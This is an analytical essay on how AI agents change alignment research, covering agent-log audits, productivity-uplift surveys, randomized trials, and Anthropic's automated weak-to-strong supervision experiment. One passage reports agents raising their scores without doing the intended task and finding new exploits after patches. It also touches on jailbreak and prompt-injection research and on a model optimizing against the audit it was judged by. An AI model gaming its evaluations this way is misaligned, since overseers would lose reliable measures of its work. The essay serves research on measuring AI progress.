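A trial that assigns compute at random could take two years, and by the end AI agents may have changed which stage is slowest. A team can track that change month by month using agent logs, which record what each person asked for, what the agent did and how the person responded. The logs show which kinds of work people are handing over and how well it goes.

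### Turning logs into data

The most useful unit to track is a task, meaning one request and everything that follows until the person accepts the result or gives up. A task can be one of several in an agent session or run over several sessions. An AI classifier uses each task's log to assign the task to a research stage and estimate how long a skilled person would have needed without AI. It also records whether the agent succeeded and how often a person had to intervene.

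The auditor then compares these figures with the hours people recorded in their diaries for the same stage. If agents are taking over the building of experiments, the logs will contain more building work while people's building hours fall. If both rise, the team is building more than it used to, and someone should find out why.

A new version of the classifier can make the work appear to change when it hasn't, so the auditor should run it on the old logs too. The auditor should also report tasks with unclear outcomes separately. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 28 succeed, 32 fail and the classifier can't tell for the other 40. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 47 percent, but the real rate could be anywhere from 28 to 68 percent. Alignment teams will probably have more unclear outcomes than most, because it takes longer to confirm that a new test really measures deception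 than to see that an agent has fixed a crash.

Interventions also differ in the time and skill they require. Telling an agent where to find a file takes a minute, while noticing that it has tested the wrong model may take an hour and some expertise. The classifier should count corrections separately from routine answers, or the total won't show how much human judgment the work still needs.

### What OpenAI found in its logs

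OpenAI has done much of this for its own research organization. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked, but by mid-August they logged 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI measured the agents' output in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and sorted it by Epoch AI's task list. Output grew in every category between January and August. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January and kept growing, and technical help and monitoring of training runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

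The increase in technical help supports OpenAI's explanation for the falling number of requests to human support staff.

OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at their tasks, with uncertain outcomes left out. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

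*The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's November follow-up, used an updated method and reported how often agents finished without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

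OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. This could affect the overall success rate because agents succeed on 79 percent of monitoring tasks but only 25 percent of tasks involving serving code. If a team's requests are split evenly between the two, its agents will succeed 52 percent of the time. If people learn to send three monitoring tasks for every serving code task, the rate rises to about 66 percent with no improvement in the agents. To remove this effect, an auditor can calculate the success rate for each category in October and then average the rates using the mix of tasks from March.

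A higher success rate doesn't necessarily save much time, either. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent completes it unaided 46 percent of the time, and the person does it by hand whenever the agent fails. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, the expected human time is

0.5 + (0.54 × 3) = 2.1 hours

which saves about 30 percent. Once checking takes more than about 1.4 hours, delegating the task costs more time than it saves. An alignment team whose results are hard to check may therefore gain much less than another team from the same agents.

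These figures cover OpenAI's whole research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and don't separate alignment teams from the rest. The November report has one figure on alignment, which shows that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew 77 percent from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any research area. But EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, transfers into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The figure roughly measures where people directed their effort, so it can't show whether agents made alignment researchers more productive.

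### Speed uplift and value uplift

Researchers who finish tasks three times as fast with AI may not produce three times as much useful research, because AI also changes which tasks they do. Speed uplift is how much faster a person completes the same tasks with AI tools. Value uplift is how much more valuable the person's total work is with those tools, including the effect of any change in which tasks they do.

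Take an invented researcher who used to spend 20 hours a week building experiments and 20 on design and analysis. AI makes building five times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, which frees 16 hours. The researcher spends them on interactive charts and extra versions of old experiments:

| Work done in a week | Hours needed without AI | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the usual experiments | 20 | 4 | 100, together with design and analysis |
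| Design and analysis | 20 | 20 | Included above |
| Charts and extra versions | 80 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 140 |

This week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so its speed uplift is 3. The old week's work now takes 24 hours instead of 40, so its speed uplift is 1.67. The value uplift is 1.4, lower than both speed uplifts. If more of the old kind of work had stayed equally valuable, the researcher could have spent the 16 saved hours on it and achieved a value uplift of 1.67.

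METR tried to measure both kinds of uplift in its survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The sample included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median speed uplift was 3, and the median value uplift was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. One asked how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, without access to AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. A third asked what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

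Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to the two questions. On the speed question, some respondents may also have pictured the tasks they do now, which gives an answer of 3 for the researcher in the table, while others may have pictured the tasks they did before AI, which gives 1.67.

The sample is another weakness. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate these gains. METR also reviewed seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It was able to inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both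 had overstated the gain.

OpenAI approached the same quantity by surveying researchers, as described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median of the 101 respondents would have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, this implies that agents multiply output by 1/0.6, or 1.67, which is within METR's range. If output also depends on compute, the implied gain is smaller.

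The median respondent would alternatively have given up 30 percent of the team's compute. A 30 percent cut in compute and a 40 percent cut in staff were therefore about equally painful. If output elasticities stay constant over cuts of that size, their ratio is

ln(0.6) / ln(0.7) = 1.43

so compute has an output elasticity about 1.4 times that of headcount. This is weak evidence that compute limited these teams more than staff did, since the choice was hypothetical and the calculation treats two medians as one person's answers. It may not hold for alignment teams at all.

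Value uplift for one person still isn't the same as faster progress for a field. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through productivity uplift would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a 40-fold acceleration of labor, and argues that about fivefold would be enough. If the elasticity is constant, the two figures imply output elasticities for labor of 0.19 and 0.43. Much of the apparent dispute about AI tools is therefore about how much labor limits research.

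METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a measurement of overall progress. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Rundown AI points out that these gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals, which includes much alignment work.

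### How task selection biases the estimates

The seven METR staff whose agent logs were described in the discussion of time records seem to have saved a lot of time by using AI. METR had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output in each log, then divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The ratios ranged from 1.5 for one person to 13 for another.

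METR treats these numbers as soft upper bounds. People use agents mainly where they expect them to help, so the logs leave out the work that AI speeds up least. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with an agent for four hours at four times the normal speed, then spends four hours in meetings. That person has done the equivalent of 20 hours of work in 8, an uplift of 2.5 instead of 4.

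The logs also include work that people do only because AI has made it easy. One staff member examined eight completed pieces of work and judged that the equivalent of 3.5 of them wouldn't have happened without AI. Those made up about 47 percent of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. In the 34 cases METR checked, the language model's estimates were usually higher than people's own, typically by less than a factor of three.

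METR's randomized trials of software developers probably have the opposite bias. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points on average, which is a good reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

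The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4 percent for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero. But some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

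A few such tasks can change the result substantially. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.6 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show a saving of 4 percent, although the saving on all ten is 33 percent.

METR also paid $50 an hour in the second trial, down from $150 in the first, which may have made people less willing to accept tedious work. The trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed the benefit of running several agents at once. In the study of logs, the person with the largest time saving ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. But that person may have used the extra agents for less valuable tasks, so the gap doesn't show how much benefit the trials missed.

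The true effect for a given group could therefore lie between a low estimate from a trial and a high one from logs, but averaging the two would be unreliable because they cover different people and tasks. Neither measures the value of the work. The trials also concern open-source software, where a developer can usually tell whether the code works.

### Is the work left to people the limit?

OpenAI expects that as automation progresses, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. The small share of planning in its agents' output seems consistent with this. If agents write the code and people still decide what to pursue, deciding seems to be the limiting stage now.

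But a token count doesn't measure the value or difficulty of work. A decision to abandon a research direction may take 50 words, while the code for one experiment may take thousands, so planning would be a small share of the agents' output even if agents made every decision. According to The Rundown AI, the people OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Those contributions would barely show up in a chart of tokens.

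Token counts can also grow much faster than the work they are supposed to represent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. Research is unlikely to have sped up fiftyfold, or four times as much as legal work.

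Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a better weighting for one of its metrics. It weights each task by human working time, so an hour spent on a decision counts as much as an hour of programming. On this index, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad request while a person supervised. However, the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it counts all hours equally even though some are worth far more than others.

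The growth in OpenAI's compute further weakens the inference. More experiments need more monitoring, so agents would have produced more monitoring output even if their share of that work had stayed the same. Compute can also limit a stage that agents have taken over, since an agent that needs only a minute to set up an experiment may still wait a week for chips.

The researcher in the table now finishes the old week's work in 24 hours, so a 40-hour week has room for 67 percent more of it. If the team's chips allow only 30 percent more experiments, the researcher needs about 31 hours, of which 26 go to design and analysis. An auditor could wrongly conclude that human work limits throughput because it takes up more than four fifths of the time on these projects, but compute limits how many of them the team can finish.

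The researcher will probably fill the nine spare hours with other work, so a diary would still show a full week. Such extra work also makes the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic hard to interpret. Some colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion that researchers' output more than doubled. A comment on Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas while finding good ones "about as often as before". The extra code is producing more good ideas if that means as often per idea tested, but no additional ones if it means as often per month.

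The claim that human work is the limit would be more convincing with evidence that people are spending more hours on that work, that finished output from agents is waiting for them, and that this output is worth having. OpenAI's published data don't establish any of these for its alignment teams.

### Following the same alignment researchers

A better study would follow the same alignment researchers for at least a year. If the group changes, average AI use can rise just because enthusiastic users joined the team. New members should still take part, but the auditor should report their results separately.

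The team would collect logs from every AI tool it uses and sort the tasks into the same stages it uses in its diaries. The auditor should also record how much compute the team used each month and how long experiments waited for it.

To measure value, people outside the team would grade a random sample of each month's finished work without knowing how much of it AI had done. Researchers would say which pieces they would have done without AI. Their managers would answer the question about equally valuable work for them, since METR expects managers to give more grounded answers about value than staff. A brief annual poll wouldn't be enough. METR's (2026) review of an Anthropic risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

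Unfinished work needs a separate record, including experiments that agents completed but nobody assessed, drafts that nobody read, and abandoned projects. These can be the first sign that faster building has made a different stage the limit on throughput, and a study of successful tasks would leave them out.

Chan and colleagues recommend comparing alignment with capabilities research. The best comparison for an alignment team is a capabilities team in the same company, because both get new AI models at about the same time. Suppose two invented teams of eight produce these monthly figures:

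| | Alignment, March | Alignment, September | Capabilities, March | Capabilities, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent building | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Hours spent judging results | 200 | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Experiments finished | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Results waiting for assessment | 5 | 60 | 5 | 6 |
| Value of assessed findings | 100 | 120 | 100 | 180 |

The values are relative to each team's own output in March, since alignment findings are hard to compare with capabilities findings. Both teams halved their building time and doubled their experiments, so their agent logs might look almost identical. But the alignment team spends twice as long judging results as it did in March and still has 60 results waiting to be judged, and its output has risen by only 20 percent.

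Judging seems to limit the alignment team's output, but the 60 results waiting to be judged might come from experiments that someone did only because they had become easy to run. The raters could assess a random dozen of these results. If they are as valuable as the results the team has already assessed, more time for judging would raise the team's output. If they are nearly worthless, the team should choose its experiments more carefully instead of hiring someone to work through the backlog.

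Two teams can differ for many other reasons, such as a new manager or a larger allocation of chips, so the study would need several pairs of teams. The task categories should also stay fixed, because people who can see a growing backlog may start to call it exploratory work.

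## Automating part of the work and seeing what stops progress next

When a team's output rises over a year, it is hard to tell which of many changes caused it. A more direct test is to greatly expand one stage, keep the others as steady as possible, and see whether output rises and where unfinished work piles up. AI agents make such tests practical because a team can use them to add hundreds of hours of labor for a week and then stop.

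In the main example from alignment research, AI agents did part of the research on one problem. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiment in April 2026.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is a small-scale version of one people may face in the future, when they have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model, the teacher, stands in for the people and labels training examples, making some mistakes. A stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. Ideally, the student learns the intended task without copying the teacher's errors.

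In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies was better. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had 4 billion. The researchers scored each training method by how much of the gap between them it closed:

performance gap recovered = (student score − weak teacher score) / (fully supervised score − weak teacher score)

The fully supervised score is what the strong model achieves after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the fully supervised model 80 percent. A student that is right 64.6 percent of the time has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that is right 79.4 percent of the time has recovered 0.97. The fraction recovered is negative if the student ends up worse than its teacher, and it is noisy when the gap is small. If only 2 percentage points separated the teacher from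 the fully supervised model, a half-point error in measuring the student would shift the fraction by 0.25.

Burns and colleagues introduced the problem in 2023, and their method proved hard to improve. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried several modifications and reported "generally negative results". Only one modification showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

Wen and colleagues call the problem outcome-gradable, meaning a program can score any proposed solution by an agreed measure. Most alignment problems aren't outcome-gradable.

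### Two researchers and nine agents

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The best recovered 0.23 of the gap.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem in parallel. They proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and analyzed the results, without a prescribed workflow. They shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. A separate server scored their predictions without giving them the correct labels. After five days and 800 cumulative hours, the agents had reached 0.97. The compute and model use cost about $18,000.

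Adding a large amount of labor therefore greatly raised the score on this problem. But if the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent only 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, their time would have cost $16,800. The two efforts are therefore closer in cost than in hours, although neither figure includes the staff time needed to build the agents' environment.

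The agents also had the researchers' code to start from, and they could invent methods, whereas the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the best of many noisy scores is usually somewhat too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods.

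The experiment also expanded several stages at once. Agents proposed, built, ran and analyzed methods, so the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 can't show which stage had been limiting people.

### Giving agents different starting points

The study also compared two teams of agents. In one team of nine, each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. In the other, the agents chose their own directions. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.69.

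To track the range of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort them into eleven families of methods and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix. Entropy is zero if all nine agents use the same family and about 3.2 bits if each uses a different one. With six agents in one family and three in another, it is 0.9 bits. The undirected agents soon converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed agents remained more spread out.

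The team of agents that received nine vague suggestions did much better than the team of the same size that didn't, though the suggestions can't have taken people long to write. This suggests that a lack of varied ideas still limited progress after labor had become plentiful. However, each condition had only one team, so luck could explain part of the difference. During development, more detailed guidance made results worse, both when it was a fixed workflow and when it was a list of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance.

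A larger follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found no benefit from human direction. Agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that were given an idea from an experienced human researcher and in another 30 where they chose their own direction.

The researchers also tested guidance on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into accepting harmful requests. They ran each of three types of team seven times: teams with no human idea, teams sharing one, and teams whose five agents each had a different one. The unguided teams finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. Five different ideas made the search more varied at first, with 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

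The two studies don't necessarily conflict. All the agents in the follow-up began with a survey of earlier research, which may have provided the variety that people had supplied in April. These agents also ran on a newer model, worked on different problems, and received specific ideas instead of vague directions. An auditor who finds that human direction helps one generation of agents should test whether it also helps the next.

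### Testing the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues next tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, checking math answers and code. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on what the strong model could do before any training, and the model was much weaker at code than at math.

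They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved a held-out evaluation score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report calls it one of the top methods, with an original score of 0.78.

The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results "vanished in production", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one attempt with one method. Wen and colleagues tried only a simple way of eliciting the production model's own preferences, and they suspect that a better one might have helped. Still, a count of methods that improved a production model would be zero, even though the original score shows almost complete success.

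The agents also found ways to raise their scores without doing the intended task. None of the authors had predicted these methods, and the agents found new ones after the authors patched the environment. People caught and disqualified the offending entries, which added some checking work.

The follow-up came closer to a useful production result. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of ten alignment failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing the model's score on the same audit, so the result doesn't show that the two models were similarly aligned overall.

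### Has the limit moved to designing evaluations?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research "is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals". Anthropic says only that evaluation could become the bottleneck.

The April experiment can't establish that evaluation limits output, because its evaluation stayed essentially the same while the amount of labor changed. It shows what agents can do once people have supplied a good evaluation. To establish the limit, someone would have to improve the evaluation and see output rise.

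People did a lot of the work behind the agents' success. They chose a problem that suited automation, as Anthropic admits, and put substantial effort into making the tests hard to exploit. Bowkis and colleagues cite performance gap recovered as a measure that people designed and agents then optimized. They expect agents to design such measures themselves eventually, and warn that a hidden flaw in one would affect all the research that relies on it.

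The follow-up comes closer to testing the claim. Its agents normally had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten alignment failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. In a separate test on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents proposed 1,188 methods in total, with each team working on a single benchmark. On each team's own benchmark, the median agent's best method closed 24 to 79 percent of the gap to a perfect score. But on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen, their winning methods made almost no difference on average.

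More than a thousand proposals produced very little general progress when the evaluation was too narrow. This is the best evidence for Wen and colleagues' conclusion, although the single-benchmark teams also differed in size from the other teams.

Gains also shrank as the search continued. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, researchers audited methods from different points on the leaderboard. On the audit's ten-point scale, the median method scored 6.2 points better than the untrained model, and the winner scored only 0.4 points better than the median. The benchmarks may no longer have been useful for finding safer methods, or the small models may already have been about as safe as they could get. The gains may also have continued at a steady rate that this small test couldn't detect.

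A different limit, closer to a shortage of ideas, stopped progress in a week-long run on a model with 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents found their best acceptable method 80 hours before the end, and none of their next 112 submissions was an acceptable improvement. Twelve submissions during the run scored higher than that method, but all of them failed a check for whether the model refused harmless requests more often. The evaluation worked well in catching this, but the agents had not found a method that made the model safer without making it less helpful.

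*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) provides a direct counterexample, though not from alignment research. The researchers had a small language model propose rules for two practical problems, scheduling factory jobs and moving computing tasks off vehicles, and passed the same proposals through three increasingly strict checks. Stricter checking did not increase the model's advantage over random proposals, and reduced it on the vehicle problem. Combining the model's proposals with the random ones improved the scheduling results, although the researchers hadn't planned this analysis.

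The study used a tiny model, and its two weaker checks chose the same proposal in almost every case. More importantly, the study varied how strictly the checks filtered proposals, while Wen and colleagues ask whether the score measures the right thing. A strict check on the wrong measure may be useless, so an auditor should specify whether they are testing a stricter check or a better measure.

Research without a ready-made score may have a different limit. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results.

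Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget for model use probably wouldn't have helped. AI reviewers also identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. The limit seems to have been the agents' judgment about what to do next. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but these results don't suggest that the limit in open-ended work has moved to evaluation.

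Several limits can also operate together. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tried to relieve three limits on agents that compete in machine-learning contests by running experiments on several chips at once, making the evaluation more reliable, and letting agents debug their work step by step. When they removed individual parts of the system, they found that each one contributed. In earlier work they cite, choosing final entries by their true test scores, which agents can't normally see, would have raised the share of runs winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, which is roughly the value of perfect evaluation at the final step.

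The case that evaluation limits progress is fairly good for problems where agents can already generate and test many plausible methods, but much weaker for the rest of alignment research.

### A stronger experiment

A better experiment would vary agent labor, compute, human directions and evaluation quality independently. Statisticians call this a factorial design. With two levels of each factor, there are 16 combinations:

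| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent labor | 3 agents | 9 agents |
| Compute | 200 chip-hours for experiments | 600 chip-hours for experiments |
| Human directions | None | A different vague direction for each agent |
| Evaluation quality | One benchmark | Five varied benchmarks and a check for side effects |

AIRA2 gives every agent its own chip, so adding chips also adds agents, which makes the effects of labor and compute hard to separate. In the factorial experiment, all the agents in a run should share a fixed pool of chip-hours. Nine agents sharing 200 chip-hours would then have to choose their experiments more carefully than three agents sharing 600.

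People should write the directions and build the benchmarks before any runs begin, and record how long each takes. If the directions take two hours and the benchmarks take 200, the directions could be the better use of people's time even if they improve the results less.

The final measure of output has to be the same in all 16 combinations, and the agents must never see it. A reasonable choice is the number of methods that still work on new datasets and a larger model, as judged by people who don't know which combination produced them. The problem should also leave plenty of room for improvement, because at a score of 0.97 out of 1, even a very useful input can raise the result by only 0.03.

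The runs need repeating because agents' results vary between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, with five runs per task for each of 432 combinations of instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time and model size. In 42 percent of cases, the same setup sometimes finished and sometimes didn't. The paper concluded that reliable comparisons need about five runs per setup.

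Extra time helped an agent only when it had enough information or a capable enough model. Someone who gave more time only to a small model with little information would have concluded that time didn't matter.

Five runs of each combination would mean 80 runs per problem. At the April price of $18,000 per run, the 80 runs would cost about $1.4 million, though runs with less labor and compute would be cheaper. Every run would provide evidence about every factor, since each factor would be high in half of the runs and low in the other half.

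Running only a carefully chosen eight of the 16 combinations would halve the cost. The results would still separate the effect of each factor from the effects of pairs, but they would not separate the effects of some pairs from each other. That makes it a poor way to save money when the purpose is to learn whether two stages limit output together. Shorter runs on cheaper problems would probably be better.

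The experiment should cover several problems, because a single problem can't represent the whole field. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes a similar design, with 144 runs covering every combination of six factors. It treats the agent, task and measure of success as separate contexts instead of averaging over them. An alignment experiment should likewise report each problem separately. At least one problem should have no automatic score, so that improving evaluation means adding hours of expert review.

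The team should also keep records of the queues for chips and for checking results. Review doesn't seem to have held up the April experiment, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to propose them themselves. But in the follow-up, agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them.

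### When two stages limit output together

Suppose the experiment produces these invented results for labor and evaluation, averaged over the other two factors. Each figure is the mean number of methods per run that pass the final test:

| | One benchmark | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 9 agents | 2.2 | 5.0 |

From a baseline of three agents and one benchmark, tripling the agents adds only 0.2 methods. Improving the evaluation also adds 0.2, but making both changes adds 3.0. Testing one change at a time would hide the shared limit, as it would with stages that run in parallel.

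The interaction is the effect of extra agents with good evaluation, minus their effect with poor evaluation:

(5.0 − 2.2) − (2.2 − 2.0) = 2.6

If the two effects just added, the interaction would be zero and the bottom-right figure would be 2.4, less than half the actual result. With one benchmark, the extra agents mostly find methods that work only on that benchmark. Three agents produce too few methods to choose from using the better evaluation.

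An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise from all four figures. Suppose the number of successful methods has a standard deviation of 1 across identical runs. With 20 runs behind each figure, as in the full experiment, the standard error of the interaction is √(4/20), or about 0.45, so an interaction of 2.6 would be unmistakable. With only five runs behind each figure, the standard error is about 0.9. The team would probably still notice an interaction of 2.6, but it could easily miss an interaction of 1.

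The table also shows how two teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. A team that already has nine agents gains 2.8 methods by improving its evaluation, so it would call evaluation the bottleneck. A team that already has five benchmarks gains 2.8 methods by adding agents, so it would call labor the bottleneck. Wen and colleagues drew their conclusion after adding a lot of agent labor, and a team with good benchmarks and few agents could reasonably disagree.

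## Telling a shortage of ideas from a shortage of judgment

AI agents have proposed 1,601 methods for reducing ten measurable alignment failures, so a simple shortage of ideas seems unlikely where a program can score them. Elsewhere, a team that complains of lacking ideas may have too few proposals, may have plenty of concerns but be unable to turn them into testable questions, or may be unable to tell which questions are worth pursuing.

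Suppose three invented teams can each run eight projects a year, and each makes two important findings:

| Team | Findings now | With twice as many concerns | With twice as many made testable | With perfect choice of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 concerns, all testable, half worth pursuing | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B: 40 concerns, 4 made testable, half of those worth pursuing | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
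| C: 40 concerns, all testable, a quarter worth pursuing, 8 chosen at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A brainstorming session would help only Team A, although an outsider might say all three teams are short of good ideas. A fourth team might choose its projects well but misread the results, and its findings would later fail when someone checked them.

### Africa's case for formalization

Africa argues that most alignment agendas resemble Team B. The argument is based on sorting research tasks by how soon AI could take them over. The timing depends on how easily people can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task draws on.

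| Category | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Week-long empirical tasks feasible by mid-2027 |
| C. Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold gain from AI as a sparring partner, with no step change within 18 months |
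| D. Strategic judgment | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to go |

Africa reports that the team explicitly says in three of its five agendas that it hasn't found the right crisp questions. This testimony is useful, but it comes from one team that specializes in conceptual and strategic questions and so probably takes on vaguer problems than most. An agenda can also lack both crisp questions and engineers. Africa is frank about the rest of the evidence, beginning the entry for quantitative evidence on formalization with "Thin!" and asking readers to suggest benchmarks.

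Some of the testimony Africa collected points to other shortages. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research named a lack of taste about what to pursue as the primary bottleneck, which belongs in category D. But he also called smart executors a key labor bottleneck, which Africa puts in category B.

Africa could be right even though researchers at Anthropic report having more promising directions than people to pursue them. A direction is a topic on which someone could do useful work, while a crisp question specifies what result would count for or against an answer. Researchers can easily come up with projects in areas with established methods. Baig and colleagues collected 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to research fellows in late 2025 and early 2026. Each project needed one or two people for four months and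 up to $15,000 of compute a month. Yet Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes finding concrete technical work that people can do today as a central challenge. The field may have a surplus of projects in some areas and a shortage of crisp questions in others.

An auditor can tell which applies by asking, for each neglected direction, what the first experiment would be and what result would make the team less worried. If nobody can answer, hiring someone to work on that direction won't help much until somebody formalizes it.

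### Why conceptual work is hardest to evaluate

There is little evidence on formalization, partly because its products are hard to score. Carlsmith distinguishes number-go-up research, normal science and conceptual research by how people can evaluate the work, regardless of how much thought it takes. The insecure-code experiment counts as normal science. Mathematics does too, because other people can check a proof.

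In conceptual research, people never get to observe whether an answer is right. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because observations could test it. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include formalizing concepts, identifying threats, and critiquing methods that nobody can test yet. Much of Africa's category C is therefore the kind of research that people are worst at evaluating. Carlsmith notes that people in philosophy agree more about what counts as good work than about the answers. A panel could therefore rate an argument highly without showing that its conclusion is true.

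A comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that normal science also relies heavily on conceptual progress, so I think an auditor should classify individual claims instead of whole projects. For example, anyone with access to a model can check the claim that it gives a misaligned answer 20 percent of the time. The claim that this answer predicts how the model would act with real power is of a different kind, even if both appear in the same paper.

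### Does the field choose problems because they are tractable?

Researchers may drift toward work that is easier to recognize as progress, even if other work matters more. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth argues that this has already happened, and compares the field to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there.

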